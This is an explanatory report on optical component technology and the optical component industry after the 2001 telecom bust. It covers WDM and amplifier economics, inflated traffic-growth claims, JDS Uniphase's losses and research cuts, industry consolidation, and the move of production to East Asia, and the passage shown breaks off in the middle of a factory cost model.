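# Optical component innovation after the 2001 telecom bust, and what it suggests about AI hardware

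## What are optical components, and what did the boom of the 1990s build?

Optical components, such as lasers and amplifiers, are the parts of a fibre link that generate, modulate, amplify, filter, switch or detect light. Almost all long-distance telephone and internet traffic passes through them. In the second half of the 1990s, carriers (the companies that run communication networks) bought these parts in quantities that a small, rather craft-based industry had never had to supply. In 2001 the orders collapsed. Component makers shut factories and cut research, and a great deal of newly laid fibre stayed dark, with no equipment attached to send light through it. The bust is a finished case to study for anyone wondering what would happen to AI chips if spending on them fell sharply. The comparison depends on some engineering, though, because the physics of one component, the fibre amplifier,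 explains a good part of why carriers built so much.

### One signal, end to end

Data travelling a thousand kilometres between two cities starts at a laser, a semiconductor chip that emits infrared light at one tightly controlled wavelength near 1.55 micrometres, where glass fibre loses the least light. The control matters because different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, an effect called chromatic dispersion. It makes a pulse that contains a spread of wavelengths smear into its neighbours.

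A modulator then encodes the data in the light by varying its brightness. Engineers can also do this by switching the laser on and off, but each switch slightly shifts the laser's wavelength, and dispersion in the fiber then smears the pulses. According to Alferness's *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, separate modulators became essential above several gigabits per second (Gb/s).

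A passive device called a multiplexer then combines the light from this laser with the light from many others, each on its own wavelength, in a single fibre. Sending many signals down one fibre this way is called wavelength-division multiplexing, or WDM. Every 50 to 100 kilometres, an amplifier makes up for the light lost in the glass. At the far end, a demultiplexer separates the wavelengths and sends each to its own photodiode, a detector that turns light into electric current. The photodiode measures only how bright the light is, a method known as direct detection.

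The total data rate of one fibre, its system capacity, is the number of wavelengths N times the line rate R, the data rate carried on each:

C = N × R

With 80 wavelengths at 10 Gb/s, C is 800 Gb/s, or 0.8 terabits per second (Tb/s), which was very high for the time. Commercial systems carried about 1 Gb/s per fibre at the start of the 1990s. The first commercial WDM systems, which carriers installed on long land routes in the middle of the decade, carried 20 Gb/s, using eight wavelengths at 2.5 Gb/s each. By the summer of 2000, the equipment maker Nortel was about to ship in volume a system that carried 560 Gb/s over 3,600 kilometres, according to *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000).

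### Why one amplifier changed the economics

Engineers had proposed WDM before the 1990s, but carriers had mostly passed it over because it was cheaper to send data faster on a single wavelength. Before optical amplifiers, every wavelength needed its own regenerator at each repeater site along the route to detect the fading light, rebuild the signal electronically and drive a fresh laser. A thousand-kilometre route with a repeater site every hundred kilometres has nine sites between its ends, so 80 wavelengths would have needed 720 regenerators in each direction.

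The erbium-doped fibre amplifier (EDFA) removed that penalty. It is a length of fibre containing the element erbium, into which a "pump" laser feeds energy. Signal light passing through picks up that energy and comes out 100 to 1,000 times stronger (20 to 30 decibels). The amplifier boosts every wavelength in its band at once, whatever the data rate, without mixing the signals. The band happens to sit around 1.55 micrometres, where fibre loses the least light. On the imaginary route above, nine amplifiers replace 720 regenerators.

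Unlike a regenerator, which produces clean new pulses, an amplifier strengthens whatever arrives, so noise and dispersion (the smearing of pulses) build up along the line. Carriers therefore needed special fibre to undo the dispersion, modulators that did not shift the wavelength, lasers that matched the multiplexer's channels precisely, and powerful pump lasers. Every WDM system that a carrier ordered created demand for these other components too.

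Carriers could therefore add capacity later, in small steps. Hausken, an analyst at the market research firm Strategies Unlimited, observed in *Success grows hand-in-hand with irony*, a trade press article written during the boom, that adding a wavelength to an existing WDM route cost a fraction of what it cost to light another fibre, especially if the carrier first had to lay one. A new carrier could bury a cable with hundreds of fibres, light a few of them, and expand by adding wavelengths to those few. Hausken presented this as an advantage of WDM, and it was, but it could also leave nearly all of the cable's fibres dark.

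Alferness points out that the amplifiers work at any data rate, so carriers with properly designed networks could also raise the rate later. They eventually went from 10 to 40 and then 100 Gb/s per wavelength by replacing only the transmitters and receivers at the ends.

### Who sold what to whom

Component makers such as JDS Uniphase, SDL and Corning sold parts to equipment makers such as Nortel, Lucent and Ciena. The equipment makers assembled the parts into transmission systems, which they sold to carriers, including old companies like AT&T and new ones like Qwest and Global Crossing. The boundaries between these groups were loose, and Nortel also had a very large components business.

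Component makers could not expand quickly. Most of the cost of a WDM part came from assembling and packaging it, according to Hausken, and suppliers were used to making small numbers at high margins, with custom methods and low yields. Meanwhile, each new wavelength needed a laser for the long-haul signal, often others for the short links between the WDM terminal and nearby switches, and a share of the pump lasers in the amplifiers.

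A chain like this amplifies changes in demand as they move up it. As an invented example, suppose carriers buy 100 transmitters a month, and the equipment maker keeps three months' supply, or 300, in stock. Carriers then cut their purchases to 70 a month. Three months' supply is now only 210, so the equipment maker has 90 transmitters too many. If it works off the excess over three months, it will order only 40 a month from the component maker during that time, so a 30% cut in the carriers' purchases becomes a 60% cut in the component maker's sales.

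The drop in orders is even larger one step further up the supply chain. Suppose the component maker buys its laser chips from a specialist and also holds 300 of them. If it now expects to use 40 a month, it wants only 120 in stock. The other 180 would last more than four months, so it can stop ordering chips altogether during that time. Supply chain specialists call this the bullwhip effect. A shortage beforehand makes it stronger, because buyers who fear they won't get their parts order extra and hoard.

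Because optical components last for years, their sales would swing even if nobody held inventories. A carrier with 1,000 wavelengths in service buys 1,000 more to double its network. To double it again the following year, it would buy 2,000. If it decides to grow by only 25% instead, it buys 500, a quarter of what its suppliers had planned for, although its network is still growing. Component sales depend far more on how fast networks grow than on how large they are, which is why a mistaken belief about growth could do so much damage.

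### A hundred days or a year

The belief was that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, or in some versions every three or four months. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce printed the hundred-day version in a report on the digital economy and credited it to UUNET, then one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. Odlyzko (2010) pointed out in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, that the department had taken the figure from a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to UUNET's Mike O'Dell. By 2000 Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had claimed in a book, without a source, that data traffic in general doubled every 90 days in 1999. Galbi, an economist at the FCC, remarked that such claims had become more general and authoritative the further they got from their origin.

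Traffic that doubles every hundred days grows more than twelvefold in a year. Measured growth was far slower. In *Internet growth*, written while he was a researcher at AT&T, Odlyzko estimated that traffic on the main US internet routes had roughly doubled each year since 1997, growing by 70% to 150% annually. His evidence was partly circumstantial because most carriers did not publish their traffic, but other estimates were much closer to his than to a doubling every hundred days. A joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, which drew partly on Odlyzko's work, put growth close to 100% a year, and the consultancy RHK put it at about 200%.

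The gap compounds quickly. Over three years, annual doubling multiplies traffic by 8, and doubling every hundred days multiplies it by nearly 2,000.

Odlyzko's best argument against the claim that internet traffic doubled every three months requires no private data. Doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic 16-fold each year, or almost 17 million times over the six years. The government-funded backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the start of that period. After that much growth, even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have been drawing about 1.5 megabits per second, day and night. Most users at the time had modems that ran at 28 kilobits per second at best, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

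The claim came partly from real growth, since traffic did double every three or four months for a while in 1995 and 1996. UUNET's way of counting may also have contributed. Galbi cites a report that the company measured its network by multiplying bandwidth by distance, so a network extended from 100 to 1,000 route miles at the same data rate would count as ten times larger. That is a reasonable measure of the size of a company's network but a poor measure of how much traffic its customers send.

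Investors heard the claim from people who stood to gain from it. James Crowe, head of the new carrier Level 3, used it at a meeting with financial analysts on the third quarter of 2000 to argue that the US supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. Odlyzko thinks the myth surely helped to inflate optical networking shares. That seems right, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Hausken assumed growth of "100% or greater", much nearer the measured figure, and conceded that existing networks could handle current traffic on most routes. He still concluded that building too much was safer for a carrier in that market than building too little.

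### Debt, trenches and shortages

Regulation had changed too. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local and long-distance markets to new competitors, and other countries were deregulating at about the same time. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and argue that it can be understood only through the changes in both technology and regulation, which together made the market's future very hard to forecast. New carriers had no old equipment to pay off and could start with WDM, so established carriers had to respond even if their networks were in good order.

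Rival companies built the same routes several times over. A telecom consultant told Gerena, a writer for the Richmond Federal Reserve, that in Washington, D.C., each company was laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

Much of this was paid for with borrowed money. The telecom industry accumulated over $1 trillion of debt worldwide, according to Noam (2006). Lucent, Nortel and other equipment makers lent carriers the money to buy systems from them, a practice known as vendor financing. The equipment maker could book a sale at once, and the young carrier got a network that a bank might not have financed. But if the carrier failed, the supplier lost both a customer and the money it had lent, and orders that had looked like demand turned out to have been funded by the supplier itself.

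Carriers were also vulnerable to falling prices, and this was visible at the time. Hausken forecast that their revenue from fixed-line services would grow by about 8.6% a year worldwide, while internet traffic was doubling. He correctly inferred that the price of carrying a given amount of traffic would have to fall steeply, and he expected the price of capacity to fall another 70% over four years. On that forecast, a carrier that had borrowed against the current price of a wavelength was in trouble even if it sold every wavelength.

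None of this worried component makers in 2000, because they could not make parts fast enough. That autumn, Slocum and Mandra (2000), a stock analyst and an investment banker, foresaw no great challenge for the industry except keeping up with demand in *Defining moment for optical components*. Nortel planned to spend $1.9 billion on capacity for optical systems and components, enough to more than double the business in 18 months. JDS Uniphase planned to add about 600,000 square feet, more than half of it in Ottawa, which would take its worldwide total past 2.1 million, according to Compound Semiconductor's *JDS Uniphase plans to invest us$ 125 million to expand capacity*.

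Companies also gained capacity by buying competitors, along with their patents and scarce engineers. JDS Uniphase, formed by a merger in June 1999, then bought three more large companies, according to its 2001 annual report: Optical Coating Laboratory in February 2000, E-TEK Dynamics that June and SDL in February 2001. The SDL deal, worth well over $30 billion when it was announced, would have given the combined company a large share of the world's supply of pump-laser chips, which power the EDFA. To win approval from the Department of Justice, JDS Uniphase agreed to sell its own pump-laser business in Zurich to Nortel for about $3 billion, roughly twice JDS Uniphase's total revenue in its 2000 financial year. Corning and Nortel also discussed a combination that would have valued Nortel's components business at as much as $100 billion, but they ended the talks within a week of the news becoming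 public.

### How much money, at the peak

Investment by publicly traded US carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002, according to Doms's San Francisco Federal Reserve study, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. These figures cover everything the companies bought, optical or not, and include some spending abroad. Census Bureau figures for the industry are usually about nine-tenths as large, so the scale is not in doubt.

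In *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, McCarthy estimated how much profit growth carriers must have expected to justify their spending. He used the telephone industry's investment rate, which is a year's investment in equipment and software as a share of the stock already in place. The rate stayed between 15% and 20% through the 1980s and mid-1990s, then reached almost 33% in 2000, the highest since 1948. On a standard economic model, a jump that large made sense only if companies expected real profits to grow by 8.7% to 10.1% a year, when they had been growing at 3.5%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions about depreciation and prices, but this was an extraordinary expectation for an old industry with a large stock of equipment.

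Component sales were far smaller, and the best figures for them cover individual companies and one product line. Hausken estimated that telecom lasers of all kinds sold for $1.95 billion in 1999. JDS Uniphase had revenue of $1.4 billion in its 2000 financial year. Nortel expected its components business to bring in $2.5 billion in calendar 2000, up from roughly $1 billion the year before. These figures can't be added together because both companies made lasers. Still, the leading component makers had sales of a few billion dollars a year, while publicly traded US carriers invested $121 billion in 2000, so even a modest change in the carriers' plans had a very large effect on the companies that made their lasers.

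Optical component makers did not foresee the 2001 bust. On 26 October 2000, JDS Uniphase reported quarterly revenue up more than 170% from a year earlier and raised its forecasts for the whole financial year, according to CNNfn's *JDS tops estimates* (2000).

### Two kinds of overhang

Economists speak of a capital overhang when companies own more equipment than they can use efficiently. Carriers had one after 2000. They owned dark fibre and empty wavelengths, and their suppliers had idle factory space. All of it would sit unused until demand returned or the owners wrote it off.

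There can also be an overhang of technique, when engineers know how to do something that nobody is buying yet. Some of this exists even when demand is rising, as it was throughout the 1990s. Alferness describes record laboratory transmissions at 2 to 16 Gb/s in the early 1990s that led to commercial 10 Gb/s systems only late in the decade. Technique doesn't wear out or need rented space, but the knowledge is largely in the heads of the people who developed it, and a company that dismisses them may lose knowledge it can't recover from the patents.

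In optical networks the two depend on each other, because a dark fibre has no fixed capacity. By the formula above, a strand that carries 20 Gb/s with eight wavelengths at 2.5 Gb/s can carry 40 times as much with 80 wavelengths at 10 Gb/s, without any digging, if the glass suits the faster signals. Every advance in lasers and receivers therefore increased the unused capacity that carriers already had in the ground. Carriers still needed components to use dark fibre, because it carries nothing until someone buys lasers, amplifiers and detectors for it. Owning it saves a carrier only the cost of the trench and the cable. A component maker's next sale competed directly with the idle equipment on fibres that carriers had already lit and the unsold parts on its customers' shelves.

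## How far did demand, research budgets and the number of firms fall?

Worldwide sales of optoelectronic components, the lasers, detectors and other parts that convert between electricity and light, were about $7 billion in 2000. In August 2002, the telecom consultancy RHK forecast 2002 sales of $2.3 billion, two-thirds less than in 2000 (McEntee, *Agere axes optoelectronics activities*, 2002).

RHK had been far more hopeful the year before. In May 2001, with orders already falling, it forecast that sales of components for WDM networks, a narrower category, would dip by about 10% that year, start growing again in 2002, and then grow by 25% to 35% a year in 2003 and 2004. RHK expected the dip because equipment makers had bought too many critical parts in 2000 and North American carriers were spending less on long-haul routes (Lively, 2001, *The evolving market for optical components*). Both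 causes were real, but they lasted much longer than RHK expected. Equipment makers still held large stocks of parts two years later, according to JDS Uniphase's annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2003).

### JDS Uniphase's sales, staff and factories

JDS Uniphase, the largest component maker, had sales of $925.1 million in the last quarter of 2000, more than ten times its sales eighteen months earlier, partly because it had absorbed several other companies. In the first quarter of 2002, it had sales of $262 million and lost $4.3 billion, according to Hatcher's *Telecoms downturn continues* (2002).

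JDS Uniphase's sales in the following quarter were about $222 million, 76% below the level of late 2000. That figure overstates demand, because about $21 million of it came from customers paying to cancel their contracts, according to Lightwave's *JDS Uniphase sales down 63%* (2002). In the whole financial year to June 2003, the company's sales were $675.9 million, less than in the late-2000 quarter alone.

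These totals understate the fibre business's decline. JDS Uniphase also made coatings for television sets and colour-shifting pigments for banknotes. Products outside communications grew from 13% of its sales in the 2001 financial year to 51% in 2003, mainly because communications sales were shrinking. Its communications sales therefore fell 88%, from about $2.8 billion to about $330 million, while the company's total sales fell 79%.

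Overall, the fall was slightly steeper further up the supply chain, as the bullwhip effect would lead one to expect. Publicly traded US carriers cut their investment by about 60% between 2000 and 2002, while component sales fell by 67%. The comparison is rough, since carriers buy much more than optics and may have cut long-haul equipment more than the rest. Some suppliers fared much worse than the average. Alcatel Optronics, the component arm of the French equipment maker Alcatel, sold 77.5% less in early 2002 than a year earlier, according to Hatcher. Its chief executive doubted that equipment makers would ever use up the components they already had. Prices were also falling, so Corning expected no extra revenue from selling 10% to 15% more fibre than in the previous quarter.

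By the summer of 2002, the carriers WorldCom and Global Crossing were in bankruptcy proceedings, and many of the new local carriers had gone out of business, according to JDS Uniphase's *Form 10-K* (2002).

JDS Uniphase cut repeatedly because the market kept turning out smaller than it had planned for. In the summer of 2001 it set out to cut costs enough to break even on sales of $350 million a quarter. Within about six months sales were well below that, so it cut again, and by 2003 the restructuring programme was in its seventh phase. Its workforce fell by 81%, from 28,677 in March 2001 to 5,489 in June 2003. Over the same period it went from 41 sites to 12, not counting sales offices, and moved some of the remaining production to Shenzhen in China.

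### What the $56 billion loss measured

JDS Uniphase lost $56.1 billion in its 2001 financial year, then the largest annual loss in US corporate history, according to Compound Semiconductor's *No turnaround in sight for JDSU* (2002). The loss is probably the best-known figure from the bust, but it provides very little information about optical technology.

Most of JDS Uniphase's $56 billion loss in the 2001 financial year came from revaluing companies it had bought. Its sales that year were only $3.2 billion, too little for its operations to have lost so much. When one company buys another, it records whatever it pays above the value of the identifiable assets as "goodwill". JDS Uniphase had paid with its own shares and recorded most of the goodwill at its share price on the day it announced each deal. Share prices then collapsed, and it wrote down goodwill and other long-lived assets by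 $50.1 billion. The write-down reflects how highly investors had valued optical companies in 1999 and 2000.

The same applies to the $4.3 billion loss in early 2002. Over that full financial year, write-downs and the amortisation of past purchases accounted for $7.3 billion of the $8.3 billion operating loss.

The sale of JDS Uniphase's pump-laser business in Zurich shows how quickly this paper wealth disappeared. Nortel had agreed to pay about $3 billion for the business, but the Nortel shares it paid with were worth $1.95 billion when the sale closed in February 2001. Within months, JDS Uniphase sold 41 million of the 65.7 million Nortel shares it received for $659 million. Over two years, it wrote down the rest by $699 million, nearly all of their value at closing.

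Some of the write-downs did involve physical goods. The company wrote off $510.6 million of inventory in 2001, $203.9 million in 2002 and $60.1 million in 2003 because it no longer expected to sell the parts. Its gross margin, the percentage of sales left after production costs, fell from 28.6% to minus 6.6% in 2002 and recovered only to 8.2% in 2003. Production costs therefore exceeded sales in 2002, even before research and administration. Those costs include the inventory write-offs, without which the margin that year would have been about 12%.

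### Research money, and research as a share of sales

JDS Uniphase's research spending fell every year from 2001 to 2005, but as a share of sales it first more than doubled.

| Financial year (to June) | Sales ($ million) | Research ($ million) | Research as share of sales | Research staff at year end | All staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3,232.8 | 325.9 | 10.1% | 2,350 | 19,948 |
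| 2002 | 1,098.2 | 254.8 | 23.2% | 1,240 | 9,222 |
| 2003 | 675.9 | 153.7 | 22.7% | 674 | 5,489 |
| 2004 | 635.9 | 99.5 | 15.6% | 647 | 6,041 |
| 2005 | 712.2 | 93.7 | 13.2% | 532 | 5,022 |

The share rises whenever sales fall faster than research does:

new share = old share × (1 − fall in research) ÷ (1 − fall in sales)

Between 2001 and 2002, research spending fell by 22% and sales fell by 66%, so research spending as a share of sales rose from 10.1% to 23.2%.

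Between June 2001 and June 2003, the company cut its research staff by 71% and its total staff by 72%, so it was not protecting researchers while it cut everything else. Sales fell faster than any company can dismiss people, and projects still cost money for months after managers decide to end them.

The 22% fall in JDS Uniphase's research spending in 2002 also understates the cut. That year's research budget included $31.3 million of share-based pay, mostly connected with acquisitions, up from $12.1 million the year before. If share-based pay and some smaller restructuring charges are excluded from both years, research spending fell by 31%.

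Technical progress depends on how much money is spent on research and how many people it employs. Developing a new laser chip does not get cheaper when a company's sales fall. At JDS Uniphase, research spending per head stayed between about $140,000 and $160,000 from 2002 to 2005, based on the average of each year's opening and closing research staff. Its research budget was 71% smaller in 2005 than in 2001, so it employed far fewer engineers.

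Research spending as a share of sales helps show how long a company can keep its research going. In 2003, JDS Uniphase spent 23% of its sales on research while its gross margin was negative, so it was paying its researchers out of savings. It still had more than $1 billion of working capital that June, but no board would allow this indefinitely. Research spending fell by a further 39% over the next two years, although sales were 5% higher in 2005 than in 2003. These changes brought research down to 13% of sales, close to its share in the boom, so the ratio alone would have wrongly suggested that things were returning to normal.

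JDS Uniphase's research budget covered coatings and pigments as well as communications components, and these made up a growing part of its business. If the company had divided the budget in proportion to sales, its communications research spending would have fallen by 73% between 2001 and 2003, compared with 53% for the company's research budget as a whole. Communications probably received more than its proportional share, since fibre components need more development work than pigments, but its research spending very likely still fell by more than 53%.

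Some of the lost research, however, was duplicated work. JDS Uniphase had bought several competitors in quick succession, and it restructured partly to end overlapping development programmes. Cancelling one of two projects to develop the same amplifier saves money and may slow progress only a little. But duplication can't account for a cut of more than two-thirds in research staff. The company was also concentrating its remaining research on the projects it considered most promising. It put more emphasis on products for city networks and local links, where it expected customers to buy sooner, while trying to keep its long-haul capabilities.

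### The large companies leave

In mid-2002, JDS Uniphase considered the component divisions of Nortel, Agere, Corning and Alcatel its most significant competitors. All four companies had left the business by the end of July 2003.

In August 2002 Agere, a communications chip maker spun off from Lucent, said it would leave optoelectronics by the following June and cut 4,000 jobs. Optoelectronics brought in only about 10% of its revenue by that August, and its management wanted to concentrate on electronic chips. A week earlier, ADC Telecommunications had announced that it was giving up its optical components, including tunable lasers and pump lasers, and closing sites in Australia, Sweden and the United States, according to McEntee.

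Agere found two buyers for the business in January 2003. TriQuint Semiconductor bought most of it and Emcore bought the rest. Four months later TriQuint sold JDS Uniphase the equipment and know-how for packaging undersea pump lasers for $6.6 million. By mid-2005 TriQuint had sold what was left to CyOptics, according to Lightwave's *Is there a future for optical foundries?* (2005). The remains of AT&T's laser business had passed through five owners in roughly a decade: AT&T, Lucent, Agere, TriQuint and CyOptics.

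Bookham, a British component maker, bought Nortel's component division in November 2002 and also bought that of Marconi, a British equipment maker. Avanex, a small Californian company, bought Alcatel's and Corning's component divisions in July 2003. Unusually, small companies were taking over operations from some of the largest companies in the industry.

In Lightwave's *The three kings of optical components* (2006), Chaffee, a consultant who had followed fibre optics since 1983, explained why the equipment makers were willing to sell their component divisions. An equipment maker that owned a component division had to pay it enough to keep it in business, which was sometimes more than outside suppliers charged. Competing equipment makers were reluctant to buy from the division because they feared it would pass their designs to its parent. In the boom, when parts were scarce, having an in-house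 supply was worth these drawbacks. Once every supplier had parts to spare, the parent was paying to keep open a loss-making factory it didn't need.

The buyers gained customers, but they also took on poor margins, ageing products and high manufacturing costs, according to Chaffee. Both companies responded by moving production to cheaper countries and dismissing experienced staff. Bookham first made a profit before interest, tax and depreciation in the quarter to September 2005.

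In 2000, Corning and Nortel discussed a deal that would have valued Nortel's component business at up to $100 billion. In early 2008, the stock market valued all of Bookham, including what it had bought from Nortel and Marconi, at only $152 million, and Avanex at $180 million, according to *No relief in sight for optical components sector* (Hanna, 2008).

Bookham and Avanex merged in early 2009 to form Oclaro, which held what was left of the former component businesses of Nortel, Marconi, Alcatel and Corning. Oclaro bought Xtellus, which made switches that direct individual wavelengths, in late 2009, and Mintera, a specialist in 40 Gb/s transmission, in mid-2010.

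### Laboratories and start-ups

These sales also changed who paid for research on components. Large telecom companies had long trained the industry's engineers. Scientists from Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecom laboratory, founded JDS Fitel, one of the two companies that became JDS Uniphase, according to Electro Optics' *Quality as well as quantity for optical communications*. An equipment maker could also use profits from complete systems to fund a component laboratory through a bad year.

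After 2003, much of the research belonged to companies that sold only components and had no other business to help fund it. By 2008, equipment makers had gross margins of around 60%, about twice those of component makers, according to an analyst Hanna quoted. The research had moved to the part of the supply chain least able to pay for it. People in the industry knew this, but Hanna reported that nobody could say which part should pay.

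Start-ups lost funding too, but the money they had raised in 2000 took time to run out. By 2003, several private companies that JDS Uniphase had invested in during the boom had closed, some through bankruptcy. Yet JDS Uniphase also reported that many start-ups were still pursuing its markets.

Raising more money was harder. According to Electro Optics, established companies had many chances after 2001 to buy smaller ones that couldn't find the capital to become global suppliers. Start-ups couldn't count on the stock market either. In early 2008, Paul Bonenfant, an analyst at the investment bank Morgan Keegan, thought it rather unlikely that any component company would go public that year.

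Bonenfant thought larger component makers, which were starting to fund development, might take the place of venture capitalists. JDS Uniphase had invested in Mintera in October 2007, and the two were developing 40 Gb/s products together. Finisar had tried to buy Nistica, a start-up that made optical switching parts, before investing in it and agreeing to sell its products. Such funding lets a start-up continue a project but ties it to one customer or distributor, and two deals could hardly replace the venture funding of 2000.

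### Did 1,000 firms become 200?

The claim that the number of optical communications companies fell from about 1,000 to about 200 by 2010 comes from Alain Couder, then chief executive of Oclaro. He gave no source and did not define what he was counting. He also had a reason to favor these numbers, because he was presenting Oclaro as the future leader of the industry's consolidation. His dates are imprecise too. He described the market of 2000, with its 1,000 companies, as steeply declining, but component makers could not keep up with their orders that year.

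Other counts from the period cover much narrower groups. In the 2005 Lightwave article on foundries, Hausken, the Strategies Unlimited analyst, found well over 25 companies that still ran factories for communications laser chips. JDS Uniphase named 15 competitors in 2003 and mentioned many private ones. These counts don't confirm that there were 1,000 companies in 2000, but they are consistent with that total if it includes every start-up and every maker of filters, connectors, coatings and test equipment.

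The number of companies very plausibly fell by a lot, given all the closures and sales. The five-to-one ratio is one executive's estimate, so no conclusions should depend on it.

More importantly, the disappearance of so many companies did not leave a few large ones in control. In early 2008 the top 11 component makers together had 65% of the market, according to figures Bonenfant presented, ranging from JDS Uniphase with 12% to Optium with 3%. Most of the companies that disappeared must have been small or have sold their operations to buyers who kept them running.

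### Why so many survived, and why margins stayed low

Senior executives of seven component makers appeared together at the industry's main conference in February 2008. They all agreed that the industry needed mergers to stop paying several times for the same research, reduce overheads and regain some power over prices, but none expected them to happen that year.

Todd Kauffman, an analyst at Raymond James, blamed ego. Ego was no doubt involved, but the incentives also discouraged mergers. When two component makers merge and close a factory, every other seller benefits from firmer prices, but only the merged company pays for the closure. It also inherits the other side's old products, as Bookham and Avanex had found. It was reasonable for each company to wait for others to merge first, even though the waiting hurt the industry.

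Companies could wait because they had money or could raise it. JDS Uniphase had reserves from the boom and a business outside telecoms. Others relied on new shareholders. Kauffman complained that each round of investors was wiped out and replaced by "a new group of idiots" who believed the promise of ever-growing demand for bandwidth. A stronger version of this belief had misled investors in 2000. Andrew Schmitt of Nyquist Capital told the same conference that daily downloads in Japan had grown by 38% a year from 2004 to 2007, but that total traffic had grown by only about 18% a year after allowing for new subscribers.

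Specialisation also kept companies alive. Hausken saw no reason why one company should lead in high-power lasers, thin-film coatings and transceiver packaging, since the skills are so different. He expected niche leaders to persist, such as the Japanese company Furukawa in one type of pump laser. An equipment maker that had designed a system around a niche leader's part would not casually replace it. And once a company has built a laser factory, it makes sense to keep it running as long as sales cover wages and materials, even if they never recover the cost of the building.

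That last point also explains much of the pressure on margins. Hausken estimated that the market for optical modules, the packaged units that contain the lasers, would be about $1 billion in 2005. The laser chip accounted for from under 5% to as much as 25% of a module's price. At roughly 10%, all the chips together would be worth $100 million a year, or an average of $4 million for each of the 25 companies with their own factories. No one can run a modern chip factory profitably on that, so most of the owners would take almost any order that helped fill the production line.

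Component makers had few buyers. JDS Uniphase's component business depended on about ten major customers, according to Electro Optics. Bonenfant traced the pressure on prices to the stock market. Investors rewarded carriers for paying steady dividends, so carriers spent less and demanded more from equipment makers, who in turn demanded more from component makers. Component makers could pass the pressure on only to their own suppliers and staff.

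Sales and profitability had improved over the previous year, but Hanna still reported gross margins of 20% to 30% in 2008. Bookham's margin was 24%, Opnext's 25%, Avanex's 28% and Optium's 30%. JDS Uniphase did better at 38%, but it also had a large test equipment business that sold mainly to carriers.

A company with a gross margin of 25% has $25 from every $100 of sales to pay for everything except making the product. If it spends 13% of sales on research, as JDS Uniphase did in 2005, it has $12 left for sales staff, administration, interest and profit. The easiest way to improve that year's profit is to spend less on research.

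## What did moving production to Asia do to research on integrated optical chips?

A component maker with a thin margin could also try to cut its production costs. During the boom, cost had mattered less than speed, because the first company to sell the newest part had the advantage. After 2001, survival depended on the cost of each unit, according to *Changing Paths* (Fuchs and Kirchain, 2007), a study of 23 companies in the optoelectronics supply chain. Companies could lower that cost by staying at home and putting several optical functions on one chip (monolithic integration), which reduced assembly. Or they could keep assembling separate parts and pay less for labour.

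Most optical component makers chose cheaper labour. According to the National Research Council's *Optics and Photonics* (2013), a majority of those in the US moved production abroad between 2000 and 2006, mainly to East Asia. Five Western companies and two Japanese ones earned 65% of the industry's revenue in 2005. All five Western companies (Agilent, JDS Uniphase, Bookham, Finisar and Infineon) moved assembly to wholly owned subsidiaries in East Asia.

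Accounts differ on how many companies also moved fabrication, the making of the chips. According to the National Research Council, all of the five except JDS Uniphase moved at least some of it. Fuchs and Kirchain, who collected data inside the factories, found that Agilent was the only US or European company to have moved fabrication, and that it had done so in 1988, to Singapore. In both accounts, companies moved assembly earlier and to a greater extent than fabrication.

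### Why separate parts travel well and integrated chips don't

Fuchs and Kirchain studied a laser and its modulator most closely. In the older, discrete design, a company makes the two as separate chips, then aligns them and seals them in one package. In the integrated design, it makes both on a single piece of indium phosphide, a semiconductor that can emit light at the wavelengths fibre carries best. The company then doesn't have to align two chips, and it has one device to handle and test instead of two.

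Packaging, assembly and testing accounted for most of the cost of either design. Moving production to low-wage factories and integrating components were therefore competing ways to cut largely the same costs.

Integrated chips were very hard to make. Only 1% to 3% of the most advanced ones worked, and a production line could run for days without producing a good one. Much of a device's performance could be tested only after final assembly, so engineers could seldom tell from a bad result which of the many earlier steps had caused it. Design, production and test engineers went to the line several times a day to look for the fault. A product lasted only about three years on the market, so a new design often replaced it before the share of working chips had stabilized.

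Companies could not easily put these engineers' knowledge in a manual and send it abroad. Even assembly took skill, because workers aligned lasers and lenses by hand with the help of machines, and the most powerful lasers required the most skill. One company sent a whole team of its American assembly workers to Asia for two weeks to teach their methods, but this failed. *Sorcery at the Technical Frontier* (Combemale and Fuchs, 2020) argues from interviews and other qualitative evidence in the industry that such knowledge can let production workers contribute to innovation too.

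Results in Asia varied by company. One needed six months to requalify its product after the move, but then matched or beat its American yields at every step, while others did worse. All of them had longer stoppages, because the people who understood the machines were in the United States or Japan, and a broken machine could stand idle for one to three days. The companies mostly made low-performance parts there, for which a settled process and a few visiting engineers were enough.

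### A factory in a spreadsheet

To compare the two plans, Fuchs and Kirchain built a model of a factory, with a module for each of 57 processes and about 25 inputs for each step, such as machine price, cycle time, labour and yield. The calculation starts from the number of good devices the company wants to sell and works backwards:

units entering a step = good units needed from that step ÷ yield of that step

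Yields multiply along the production line, so low yields are very expensive. The separate laser had an overall yield of 3.9% and the separate modulator 7.9%, so a factory had to start about 26 lasers and 13 modulators to get one working device of each type. The integrated device had a yield of 2.3%, or about 43 starts for each working device. Some faults also go undetected until a later test, and the model includes all the work wasted on a bad device before then.

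The model spreads the price of a machine, I, over s years at an interest rate d:

annual cost = I × d(1 + d)^s ÷ ((1 + d)^s − 1)

Fuchs and Kirchain used a cost of capital of 10% for the United States and 16% for East Asia. At those rates, a $1 million machine that lasts ten years costs about $163,000 a year in the United States and $207,000 in East Asia. But the East Asian factories ran 360 days a year, compared with 240 in the United States. Allowing for breaks but not breakdowns, the machine is available for about 7,450 hours a year in East Asia and 5,230 in the United States, so each hour costs roughly 11% less in East Asia despite the higher cost of capital.

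Wages differed far more. The model uses $15 an hour including benefits for the United States and $2.60 for East Asia. The East Asian figure is an average across places with very different wages. Fuchs and Kirchain observed about $0.57 an hour in mainland China and $4.51 in Taiwan.

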